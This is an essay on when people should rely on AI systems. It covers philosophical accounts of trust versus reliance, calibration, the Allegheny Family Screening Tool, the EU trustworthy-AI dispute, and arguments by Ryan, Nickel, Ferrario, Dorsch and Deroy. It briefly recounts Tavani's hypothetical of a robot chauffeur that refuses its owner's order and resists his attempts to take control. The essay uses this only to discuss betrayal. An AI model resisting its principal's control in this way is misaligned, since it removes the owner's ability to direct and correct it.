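# How much people should rely on AI systems: reliability, trust and the standards for dependence

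## Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliance on artificial intelligence means acting on what an AI system reports, recommends or does. A student who copies a chatbot's answer relies on AI, and so does a hospital that treats a patient according to a computed risk score. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and lawyers have asked when such reliance is justified, and they disagree about the standard. Some hold that a system need only be reliable, meaning consistently good at its task. Others hold that it must also deserve trust in something like the way a doctor or friend does. The answer also affects people who never use the software. American physicians, for example, use NarxCare, a set of algorithms that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, note that such a score can affect how much a physician trusts what the patient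 says.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a simpler notion than trust. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, takes his definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg: to rely on X to do something is to act on the supposition that X will do it. X can be a person, an artefact or a natural process, such as a ticket seller, a microwave door or the tide. The supposition need not be a belief. Richard Holton, whose account many philosophers follow, held that someone who relies on an event need only plan around it happening, and may doubt that it will. So a doctor who has misgivings about a program that reads scans, but writes down its answer because she has no time to check the scan again, has still relied on the program.

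Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that it is goodwill. When we trust people, she holds, we depend on their goodwill toward us, and so accept that they could harm us but don't expect them to. Russell Hardin replaced goodwill with self-interest. On his "encapsulated interest" account, the people we trust want their relationship with us to continue, and for that reason count our interests among their own. For Katherine Hawley, trusting people means relying on them to keep their commitments.

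The usual test for telling trust from mere reliance is whether a failure counts as a betrayal, as when a friend gives away a secret, or only as a disappointment, as when an alarm clock fails to ring. Baier gives an example of people relying on a person without trusting him. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are supposed to have set their day by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down. So being human is not enough to make someone an object of trust, since people can treat one another as mechanisms too. Baier also noted that reliance can outlast trust. A customer who no longer trusts fellow shoppers not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on their fear of the security guards.

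No account of what trust adds to reliance has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists the main objections. The objection to the goodwill account is Holton's confidence trickster, who relies on the victim's kindness but does not trust the victim. The objection to Hardin's account is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near for his sexual daydreams. He has an interest in maintaining the relationship and is dependable, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Other accounts drop the extra factor and say that to trust someone is simply to judge the risk of relying on them to be low. Critics complain that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance. The complaint matters in practice for AI because, if trust is just a favourable estimate of risk, asking whether a system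 must be trustworthy as well as reliable is asking the same question twice.

A recurring idea in these accounts is that trusting people involves leaving them some discretion, and that past a certain point, monitoring them more closely means trusting them less. This is in tension with the demand, common in AI policy, that people both trust AI systems and monitor them. Reliance is compatible with monitoring, because a person can rely on an instrument and still check it every hour.

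Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness. Trust is one party's attitude towards another, while trustworthiness consists of whatever properties make the other party worthy of trust. People sometimes trust those who are not trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, but would not have done so if they had known she was unqualified. Prejudice about sex, race or class also leads people to withhold trust from those who merit it.

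Much confusion about AI comes from conflating trust with reliability, and how people behave with how they ought to behave. A survey in which most respondents say they trust a chatbot is evidence about the respondents, not about whether the chatbot is good at what they ask of it. Similarly, if people cannot help responding to a fluent machine as they would to a person, designers should account for that, but it is no reason to think the response is correct.

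### Reliability and calibration

Ferrario notes that engineers commonly treat reliability as a system's capacity to perform its intended function without failure, and model it as a probability over time. Philosophers have usually required more. Alvin Goldman, writing about knowledge in 1976, called a mental process reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also do so in relevant situations that have not occurred. Applied to machines, this definition makes reliability consistent success at a stated task, including in relevant cases that have not yet occurred. A system can therefore be reliable only at particular tasks. A program may have read ten thousand scans from one hospital correctly, but its reliability at a second hospital, with different scanners and patients, depends on cases outside those ten thousand.

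Even a reliable system is sometimes wrong, so its users need a way to know when to follow it. This is called calibration, a term with two senses.

In the first, calibration is a property of the system. Many systems attach a confidence to each output, and such a system has calibrated confidence if the figures match the results: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Written out, for every confidence level *p*,

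P(answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

In the second sense, calibration describes a person's conduct. Their reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is for the case at hand. They over-rely when they follow output they should have rejected, and under-rely when they reject output they should have followed.

A hypothetical example shows how calibration and reliance are connected. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, half with 95% confidence and half with 55%, and gets 475 of the first half and 275 of the second right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated. A user who would get 70% of each half right alone would get 700 answers right by ignoring the system and 750 by always following it. The user would get 825 right (475 plus 350) by following it only on the first half. If the system gave the same answers with 75% confidence in each, it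 would still be calibrated, since 750 of the 1,000 are right. But the user could no longer tell the halves apart, so the best option would be to always follow it and get 750 right. Calibrated confidence helps people rely on a system well only if it also separates good answers from bad ones. How much they should rely on the system also depends on how well they would do without it.

The second sense comes from research on automation that is much older than today's AI. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, is the standard reference. They began with accidents. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control while it flew them into a crash.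 Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake when they rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Earlier researchers had named the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

Lee and See explained both excessive and insufficient reliance by a mismatch between people's trust and the machine's capabilities. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, and that intention leads to reliance, which is a behaviour, if circumstances allow. Calibration, a term they credited to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Neville Moray in 1994, is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They added that trust may have poor resolution, meaning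 that it changes little even when capability differs greatly, or poor specificity, meaning that a person trusts or distrusts a whole system when only one of its functions deserves it.

Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition does not require goodwill, so a philosopher of Baier's school would say that it describes confident reliance. An engineer who calls for calibrated trust and a philosopher who denies that machines can be trusted may therefore not be disagreeing. The good or harm comes from how people rely on a system, and what they say about their trust is poor evidence of that. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether operators use a system, so they may leave a trusted system unused or use one they do not trust.

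### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which both philosophers and experimenters have written about, illustrates these distinctions. The child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016. When someone reports a child who may be suffering abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or close the matter ("screen out"). The tool covers what Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, which the law allows the county to dismiss and which made up 79% of referrals in 2017. The screener gathers the details of the report, and the tool uses the county's administrative records about the people named in the report to produce a score from 1 to 20.

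According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. This is a narrower outcome than child abuse. The developers built the model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 items of data available for each. The first version also predicted whether a family would be reported again, and showed the screener the highest score that any child on the referral received on either measure. As the department explained in its methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the developers dropped the prediction of repeat reports because it was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect.

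Whether the tool counts as reliable depends on which outcome it is meant to predict. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The developers' records contained court orders, not direct measures of harm, so court orders are the ground truth against which the tool can be checked. A court may remove a child who was safe or leave one who was in danger, and a family that nobody investigates is less likely to come before a judge. A model could therefore predict removals very well but harm less well.

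No score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool compels an investigation. Some of the literature says otherwise, using wording that goes back to an earlier version of the county's page, which labelled the highest scores "mandatory screen in". Under the rules the county's human services department described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 in the household, puts the referral under a "high-risk protocol". The screener sees that label instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen-in by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older, the default is screen-out. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the automatic screen-in flag 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. For all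 other referrals, the screener and supervisor decide, using the score as one piece of information among several. Investigators and later caseworkers do not see the score.

If a score is too low and the screener follows it, a child may stay in danger. If it is too high, a family goes through a needless, intrusive investigation. The screener and the supervisor are accountable for the decision either way, but neither the child nor the parents chose to rely on the tool. Not using the tool also carries risks. The department says that before 2016, unaided screeners sent investigators to nearly half of the families at lowest risk and closed the matter for a quarter of those at highest risk. These figures are evidence of poor screening only to the extent that the risk ranking is accurate, but the right question is still whether people make better decisions with the score than without it.

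### The European guidelines and the dispute

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group based trustworthy AI on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. It used "explicability" to mean that people should be able to learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. It derived practical requirements from these principles, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The Commission built on the guidelines when it proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in 2021.

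Few people objected to the requirements, but some objected to the word "trustworthy". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had sat on the expert group, called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. If trust requires goodwill or commitment and software has neither, then calling a risk model trustworthy mistakes what kind of thing it is and may lead people to expect loyalty from a product. Defenders of the term replied that trust in machines need not mean the same thing as trust between friends, or that the word properly refers to the people and institutions behind the machine. In late 2025, Ferrario wrote that the dispute had no foreseeable end.

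Part of the dispute is about words, but three questions would remain even if everyone agreed on what they mean. The first is whether the standard for depending on an AI system should be its reliability or some fuller notion of trustworthiness. The second is whether depending on a system requires a moral judgment about whether an agent does the right thing for the right reasons or is accountable for what it does, and whether that judgment applies to the software or to the people who build and deploy it. The third is what reliability would require in practice if it were the standard. In Allegheny County, that means deciding which outcomes to test the score against, what to tell screeners about how often it is wrong, and who may overrule it.

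## Philosophical arguments on whether AI can be trusted

Metzinger's complaint about "trustworthy AI" was not that AI systems are untrustworthy, as a swindler is, but that the question does not apply to them. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who reject the complaint, compare the alleged mistake to giving colours to numbers. They set out the argument behind it in three steps:

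1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations, towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The argument that AI cannot be trusted is valid, so anyone who thinks it can be must reject a premise. Most of them deny that trust requires motives or moral obligations, while a few say that machines have non-moral obligations. Others accept the conclusion and say that the proper objects of trust are the people and institutions behind the machine.

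### The category mistake

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, defends both premises by testing AI against three kinds of accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting people means predicting, after weighing the pros and cons, that they will do what one needs, whatever their motives. On the affective account, it means counting on their goodwill, as Baier held. On the normative account, it means expecting them to do what they ought to do. All three require the person trusting to have confidence in the other party, think it competent, and be vulnerable to what it does.

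Ryan grants that AI can meet these shared conditions. Many people lack confidence in it (half of the 1,000 Americans in one survey said they feared AI), but confidence can grow, as it did with trains and telephones. Its competence depends on engineering. People are vulnerable to systems that drive cars or process insurance claims, even if they never chose to use them.

Ryan holds that a computer that will not start, like a dog that tears up the couch, can disappoint its owner but not betray them. He borrows a case from Herman Tavani, a philosopher more willing to speak of trust in machines. Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur, Johnny. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders Johnny to drive through a red light, but Johnny refuses and resists his attempts to take control. Tavani says he would feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse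 Johnny of betrayal, since its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

The other obstacle to trusting AI is its lack of motive. The affective account requires a party that can be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and Ryan argues that nothing matters to a system that feels nothing, however well it imitates emotion. The normative account requires a party that people can blame. Andreas Matthias had argued that when machines learn and act in ways their makers do not control, nobody can fairly be held responsible. Ryan answers that if a fault in a car's software caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility by citing the car's autonomy. He thinks someone has to answer for the harm, and that calling the car trustworthy makes it easier for the company to avoid doing so.

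Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considers general AI speculative. A chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject is not narrow in that sense. But his argument depends on whether a system can feel or be held responsible, and being able to do more tasks does not show whether it can do either.

AI meets all the conditions of the remaining account, the rational one, so Ryan has to show that this account does not describe trust at all. He notes that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their word, so they can trust parties with poor records. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that competent judges with the same evidence should agree about whether someone is reliable, but need not agree about whether to trust them. These points show that trust between people can go beyond the evidence, but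 not that a prediction based only on the evidence is never trust, and a defender of the rational account can deny that claim. They also suggest that trust, as Ryan understands it, would be a poor guide to using a machine, because that decision should depend on the evidence.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. Brendan relies on Dr Smith, who has treated him for 15 years, to relieve the pain of a chronic illness. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley attributes the difference to motive and obligation, and argues that a diagnostic system has neither. If it misses a fatal illness, people will blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, and it would be misguided to blame the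 program.

Hatherley also argues that AI could deprive patients of a trusting relationship with their doctors, which is valuable in itself and makes patients more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and keep to their treatment. If AI remains a tool like the stethoscope, patients will go on trusting the doctor who interprets its output. But if it becomes more accurate than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something they cannot trust. The evidence that AI outperformed doctors was thin when he wrote. He cites a 2019 review which found that deep-learning systems already matched clinicians at certain diagnostic tasks, but only 14 of the 31,587 articles its search returned had compared the two on the same test data.

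None of this is an argument against relying on accurate systems. Hatherley thinks doctors should defer to them, but he worries that patients would then lose trust in their doctors. It is not clear that they would. A doctor who follows a program's diagnosis still chooses which program to use, notices when a case is unusual and explains the result, and her patients can trust her to do these things well.

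One objection to the arguments from betrayal and motive is that they only describe how philosophers use the word "trust". Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, tries to avoid this objection by asking what trust is for. He draws on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who explain trust by the need it serves. People are vulnerable because they depend on one another, and trust helps them overcome that vulnerability. It can do this only if the trusted party can respond to it. Telling a colleague that one is counting on her may give her a further reason to do what she is trusted to do, but telling a risk model has no effect. Al concludes that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and be held responsible.

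Ryan and Pepijn Al draw the boundary of what can be trusted in different places. Ryan groups dogs with computers and elevators as things that can only disappoint, while Pepijn Al allows that animals and institutions could respond to trust but excludes narrow AI systems. Chatbots make his boundary harder to draw because their output changes with what users tell them. To exclude them, he would have to explain how responding to trust differs from responding to words about trust.

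### Trust without goodwill

According to the philosopher Philip Nickel, trusting something means giving it discretion over a matter one cares about, while predicting that it will do its job and holding that it ought to. On this account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she lets it settle the diagnosis and expects it to serve its purpose. If it fails, its designers are morally responsible. Nickel thus separates being trusted from being answerable for that trust, while Ryan keeps the two together. One objection is that if people feel betrayed by the designers, they were trusting the designers all along.

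Even so, Nickel's account is useful in practice because it focuses on how far a person has handed over a decision. A call screener in Allegheny County who weighs a family's score against everything else in the report still makes the decision, but one who accepts the software's default without thinking has handed it over, regardless of who the rules allow to override it.

C. Thi Nguyen drops the requirement of obligation as well. In his view, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability, so people can trust a rope or the ground they walk on. He thinks they need this attitude because nobody could carry out a plan while re-examining everything it depended on. On this account, Kant's neighbours did trust him if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear. Anyone who shares Baier's view of that case will think the account counts too much as trust.

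Nguyen's account can, however, make sense of distrust. If trust cannot apply to AI, neither can distrust, and people can only decline to rely on it. Many cannot decline, because an employer or a public office has decided for them. On Nguyen's account, they can still distrust the system by continuing to question it.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) made a similar reply to Hatherley in *Trust does not need to be human*, arguing that he had assumed from the start that trust is a relationship between humans. In their view, as Zanotti and colleagues explain it, a doctor at first relies on a system while she gathers evidence about its performance, and trusts it once she stops looking for more. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that the end of monitoring is enough to separate trust from reliance. They also doubt that argument can settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about which relationships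 are examples of trust and so have no agreed cases for testing a definition.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp dispute the other premise, that machines have no obligations. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that artefacts get their obligations from their functions. An artefact has the function its designer intended, but it may also have one that comes from its history. For example, people go on making knives because knives have cut things well, so cutting is a knife's function. If the two functions conflict, the historical one prevails. A knife designed to be blunt is therefore still a bad knife. Similarly, a cancer-detection program designed to miss common tumours would be untrustworthy even if it worked exactly as designed, since people go on making cancer-detection programs because they find tumours.

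This account lets Simion and Kelp explain degrees of trustworthiness without appealing to goodwill, and justify the requirements that policy documents list. A credit-scoring system may be obliged to explain its decisions because people need to know how to improve their scores. The obligation may be weaker for a diagnostic system, since few laypeople could follow the explanation.

A critic objected that a system's function may serve someone other than the person relying on it. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post to show, exist because they increase engagement and sales. They do this well, partly by encouraging compulsive use and sometimes by leading people towards increasingly extreme content. They fulfil both their designed and historical functions, so they would count as trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. Similarly, a credit model might be accurate overall but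 much less accurate for a small minority, and the lender would have no reason to replace it.

The critic suggested deriving a system's obligations from the role it plays in a social practice. Medical diagnosis, for instance, should leave patients able to understand their condition and consent to treatment. A program that cannot explain its diagnosis may be acceptable as long as doctors can explain it, but not if doctors come to depend on the program so heavily that they no longer understand their patients' cases.

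This objection matters even to people who care only about reliability. A recommender can be highly reliable at the task its owner set, such as holding users' attention, and still be bad at what those users want from it. How well it holds their attention is therefore no guide to how far they should follow its suggestions.

Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" by asking what it is useful for. They observe that only one of the seven requirements in the European guidelines, technical robustness and safety, covers the algorithm's performance. They therefore propose two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI, with a common core. Both apply where someone is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain, and both require reliability plus something else. Between people, this may be goodwill or moral obligation, while for AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency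 and respect for users' autonomy. They also mention the easier option of treating "trustworthy AI" as a metaphor.

Zanotti and colleagues' main example only partly supports their claim that reliability is not enough. Programs that detect skin cancer have matched or beaten human specialists in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. On Goldman's definition of reliability, which covers more than past cases, a program that fails on dark skin was never reliable for those patients. Their other concerns, about opacity and about who answers for a wrong diagnosis, do go beyond reliability, but Ryan could also accept these as demands on the organisations that build and use the program.

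### Trust in the people behind the system

Ryan has no objection to trusting those who develop and run AI. He disagrees with Buechner and Tavani, who argued that people often trust a whole network without having any particular member in mind, and that AI can be part of such a network. One of their examples is an eBay auction, which involves technical staff, financial advisers and developers as well as software. Ryan replies that eBay's users rely on the website and its algorithms, but trust the company to protect them from fraud. He also uses another of their examples against them, in which a passenger who gets poor service may resent the airline and not any one employee. If so, Ryan says, the passenger had trusted the airline as a whole, which is no reason to extend that trust to each of its parts, human or software.

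Philosophers disagree about whether trusting an organisation amounts to anything more than trusting the people in it. Either way, deciding whether to trust an AI system's maker requires evidence that tests of the system don't provide. Tests can show how well a system performed last month, but not whether its maker will disclose faults, correct them, and avoid changing the product in ways that harm its users. If the maker updates the software often, how much people should rely on it next year depends partly on how the maker behaves. But trust in a company cannot replace tests of its product, because a company's honesty doesn't determine how well its system works.

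### Trust as efficient reliance

Ferrario, whose account appeared online in December 2025 and in a 2026 journal volume, argues that reliance is the basic relation and that trust is a quantity belonging to it, roughly as speed belongs to a journey, rather than reliance plus something else. In his view, people who rely on something always trust it to some degree. The idea comes from Mariarosaria Taddeo, who developed it for dealings between artificial agents, and Ferrario had already worked on a mathematical version with Loi and Viganò. His new account adds a justification for it. People expect their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and based on what the system can actually do, and he argues that treating trust as a quantity makes sense of these expectations.

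His example is Bob, a pulmonologist in a busy hospital who uses an AI system's predictions to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. His reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgment when it is wrong. Bob does this well, but very slowly. He frequently checks the system's documentation against the latest research and interrupts colleagues on their rounds for second opinions. He has even had a data engineer build him an interface that shows technical details such as the system's retraining schedule. When his colleagues tease him, he answers that you can never be too sure, but they use the same system equally well with far less effort.

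Ferrario says that Bob and his colleagues can have the same record of right and wrong decisions but differ in how much they trust the system. Other things being equal, trust falls as people spend more time, thought and favours on monitoring the system. It rises with the gain they expect, net of possible losses, and that gain grows with their confidence that the system will be right. For example, Bob and a colleague might each rely appropriately in 90 cases out of 100, while he spends twenty minutes on each case and she spends two. Their reliance is equally appropriate, but hers is more efficient, so she relies on the system with more trust.

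Trust can also rise while monitoring stays the same. Ferrario supposes that the hospital requires Bob to carry out a series of checks. As Bob learns more about the system, his confidence can still grow, and so can his trust. This eases the tension between trusting AI systems and having to monitor them, but only by letting confidence make up for the checks.

People may monitor a system little and feel confident in it because they are careless, so Ferrario also requires reliance to be calibrated. In his usage, which differs slightly from Lee and See's, reliance is calibrated when it results from a correct assessment of the system's capabilities, including its accuracy, safety, robustness, fairness and transparency. A system is trustworthy if its capabilities give people reason to rely on it with high trust, and so without wasting effort on checks. Using the special interface takes Bob effort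 now, which lowers his trust, but what he learns from it may justify fewer checks later. Calibrated reliance can still go wrong in a particular case, because even a good system makes occasional errors.

This account has the advantage of being testable. Ferrario suggests giving some doctors a version of a system that explains its predictions, and following them over repeated use to see whether they rely on it more appropriately and check it less. He concedes that nobody has yet systematically validated the mathematical model, and that it does not cover how users form their confidence. He also expects some philosophers to keep insisting that trust involves moral obligations or feelings.

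It is less clear that Bob is wasting his time. Ferrario stipulates that the colleagues do as well as Bob, but he acknowledges that doctors usually cannot tell at the time whether a prediction is correct. They find out by checking. If the hospital bought a new scanner and the system became less accurate, Bob would probably notice first. His checks are wasteful only if the system stays as good as it has been, and knowing that takes evidence. Ferrario's measure describes how sparingly people check. To decide how much checking is enough, they would still need to know how reliable the system is and how much harm its mistakes would do.

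### What turns on the dispute

Even if Ryan's argument for denying AI trust is sound, it leaves open how much anyone should rely on AI. He says that AI can be reliable and that denying it trust does not mean distrusting it. Suppose two doctors agree about how often a diagnostic system is wrong, how much harm its errors do, and how well they would manage without it. If one, after reading Ryan, says she merely relies on the system, and the other, after reading Nguyen, says he trusts it, their disagreement gives neither of them a reason to use it more or less.

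The disagreement would matter if the second doctor had also stopped checking the system's answers. Following an answer without thinking is much riskier than following it after verifying it, so it requires stronger evidence that the system is reliable. Nickel, Nguyen and Ferrario all make this difference central to trust, which makes their accounts useful in practice whether or not their definitions are right. Accepting Zanotti and colleagues' view would also change how people act, because an accurate system would count as untrustworthy if it were unfair or if nobody could be held accountable for it. But the reasons for this are moral, and people can state them without mentioning trust. Some philosophers also deny that a system needs to be trustworthy in any moral sense.

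Using the word "trust" for AI may also affect how people behave. Ryan fears that it misleads them about what AI can do and helps companies avoid responsibility. Defenders of the wider usage reply that people need to be able to voice distrust of powerful technology. Alessio Tacca, of the University of Tasmania, describes a similar disagreement, which he considers unresolved. He finds that accounts which allow trust in AI fit everyday language and current policy better, though critics say they overlook the ethical core of trust. The standard view, he finds, preserves that core but misdescribes how people engage with AI. Researchers could test by experiment whether the word leads people to rely on AI too much, without having to define trust first.

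Hatherley's concern would remain whatever such experiments found. A patient might reasonably prefer a doctor she can trust to a slightly more accurate program, because the relationship matters to her. That would be a reason, unrelated to reliability, to rely less on the program. How much weight this reason deserves depends on how many more errors the doctor would make and on whether patients have to choose between the two.

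## Philosophical arguments on whether reliability is enough

Hatherley's patient may have good reason to prefer her doctor to a more accurate program, but that doesn't settle whether the program itself needs a moral character. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that it does not. Like Ryan, they think today's machines cannot be trustworthy. Their more original claim is that making machines trustworthy would not help. Someone deciding whether to follow a system's advice needs the system to be reliable and some indication of when it is likely to be wrong, and a machine with a moral character might provide neither.

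### Dorsch and Deroy's argument

The argument concerns systems that help people make decisions, and its main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It has five steps:

1. People who use such a system are vulnerable because its advice may be wrong.
2. They would not be vulnerable in this way if they followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.
3. Giving the system a moral character would not help them do this.
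4. Making it reliable, and having it report how reliable it is, would help them.
5. Therefore such systems should be reliable and report their reliability, but need not be morally trustworthy.

Dorsch and Deroy define reliability as consistent competence, adapting Goldman's definition. They mention users of a screening tool who thought it unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they reran it with no obvious change in the inputs. Such inconsistency suggests that the tool is unreliable even if nobody knows which score was correct.

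Reliability gives people some reason to depend on an agent, but other facts can outweigh it. A man who knows that his cousin is reliable has reason to let her collect him from the airport. If he also knows that she is immoral, her reliability may even count against her, since he can rely on her to behave badly. Moral trust therefore requires more than reliability. Dorsch and Deroy describe it as the expectation that someone will do the right thing for the right reasons in a given context. For example, someone who morally trusts a data scientist expects her to gather data that represent the population she is studying, and to do so because this avoids bias.

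To act for the right reasons, an agent must respond to moral norms, which Dorsch and Deroy distinguish from merely following rules. They draw on the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who described two ways of responding to a norm. Animals can feel its grip, as when two dogs meet on neutral ground and perform an elaborate ritual that neither chose. Humans can also think about a norm as a norm, and so decide to follow it. Dorsch and Deroy hold that current AI can do neither. They liken a system that adjusts itself to comply with a moral rule to Jupiter obeying the laws of physics, and contrast both with a child who decides not to steal because stealing is wrong. Parts of their argument are open to dispute, especially the claim that emotion requires a body regulating its own metabolism, but their main conclusion does not depend on that claim.

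To show that moral character would not help, they imagine replacing the Allegheny tool with a morally perfect person who gives the call screener a score for each family. Being good does not help her know which facts about a family predict harm to a child, so it need not make her scores more accurate. It also does not help the screener tell which scores are right. An amoral expert who knew the relevant statistics would be more useful. Emotions would not help much either. If the screener learned that a score of 15 came from fear rather than sadness, the screener would still have to find out what the fear was about.

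The morally perfect person would be more useful than this suggests. A conscientious colleague would tell the screener when she was guessing, point out what made a case unusual, and admit a mistake she noticed a week later. Dorsch and Deroy can reply that a machine could supply the same information without a conscience, and that a conscientious person who overestimates her own ability will sincerely mislead others. Both replies are sound, but a machine can replace the colleague only where engineers know what it should report, and she might also raise problems nobody had asked her to look for.

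Dorsch and Deroy's argument would be more convincing without their stronger claim that vulnerability to AI can never be justified. They write that reliability is only one reason in favour of such vulnerability, and that the knowledge that AI cannot act for moral reasons always defeats that reason. If so, reliability would never be enough, and the claim conflicts with their own conclusion. The example of the cousin does not support it either. Her immorality counts against her because she may mean harm, whereas a risk model with no moral sense need not have any intentions.

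Dorsch and Deroy say that moral character matters between people because it can make up for missing evidence. Suppose a woman asks her partner, who has never cut hair, to cut hers. He has no record at the task, so it makes little sense to call him reliable. But she knows he will be careful because he respects how she would feel if he were careless, and that may be reason enough to let him try. Dorsch and Deroy say such trust usually works because being a good person is sometimes a rough guide to being good at a task. They think nobody needs it for a machine-learning system trained on cases with known answers, because those answers also show how reliable the system is.

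Dorsch and Deroy therefore propose that scientists and policymakers call a system "trustworthy" only when the word means something more than "reliable". For example, parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the Allegheny tool tends to treat a case as more severe as reports accumulate. If the tool learned to discount retaliatory reports, a defender of trustworthy AI might say that it had corrected a moral mistake and so become more accountable. Dorsch and Deroy would say that it had only become more reliable. Their rule would still allow Zanotti and colleagues to speak of trustworthy AI, since they mean fairness and transparency as well as accuracy, but it would stop a company from calling its product trustworthy merely because it did well in tests.

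### What a system should report

Dorsch and Deroy argue that a system can be consistently competent only if it monitors itself. It must compare its own decisions with an internal model of how it should perform, and use the result to correct what it does next. Psychologists call a similar ability in people and animals procedural metacognition, hence the phrase "quasi-metacognitive machines" in the paper's title. The requirement seems too strong, since a pocket calculator is consistently competent without monitoring itself. But a system that sometimes errs is easier to use well if it can indicate when it is likely to be wrong.

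Dorsch and Deroy therefore want the Allegheny tool to report a reliability score alongside the existing risk score. A screener could then distinguish a risk score of 18 with 80% confidence from the same score with 20% confidence. They also want the tool to explain the reliability score, partly by reporting what would change it. For example, it might report a reliability of 90 out of 100 because of a parent's recent drug charges, and add that the figure would fall to 20 without them. Dorsch and Deroy note that screeners have asked for this type of explanation, and they cite experiments that they read as showing that reliability scores help people decide when to follow a system.

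The proposal is sensible but underspecified. One of the suggested scores, F1, summarises a model's performance over a whole set of test cases, so a screener cannot use it to decide which of today's cases to doubt. The proposal also leaves unclear what the 80% would measure. The Allegheny score already expresses the probability of a court-ordered removal, so a second figure would have to measure something else, such as how much the score would have changed if the developers had trained the model on a different sample of referrals, or how many past families resembled this one. Either might help, but the screener would need to know which one she was looking at. The explanation has a similar problem, because a drug charge is more naturally a reason to think a family is at risk than to be confident in the estimate.

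### New tasks and general-purpose models

Dorsch and Deroy limit their claim to machine-learning systems trained on data with ground truth, or known correct answers. The Allegheny tool only partly meets this condition, because its ground truth is court orders rather than harm. In a reply in the same journal later in 2024, a critic agreed that people should make full use of reliability scores, but argued that they would still lack some of what they ought to know. The critic concluded that a trustworthy machine, if anyone could build one, might still have a role.

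One reason is that the cases a system handles in use are never quite the ones it was trained on. The training data may be old or include too few people from some groups. A system that performs well with random noise in its inputs may do much worse when someone is trying to fool it. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, says the basic assumption behind machine learning is that the world will not change drastically, so past events are a guide to future ones.

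This sort of novelty also arises outside AI. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that drawing general conclusions from limited evidence always risks error, even in research done entirely by humans. He uses the point against the demand that AI systems be fully transparent before scientists rely on them, but it applies here too. Each patient who takes a blood test is a new case, yet people rely on the test without requiring it to have a moral character. The sensible response is to check whether new cases resemble the old ones, and to test the system again if they do not.

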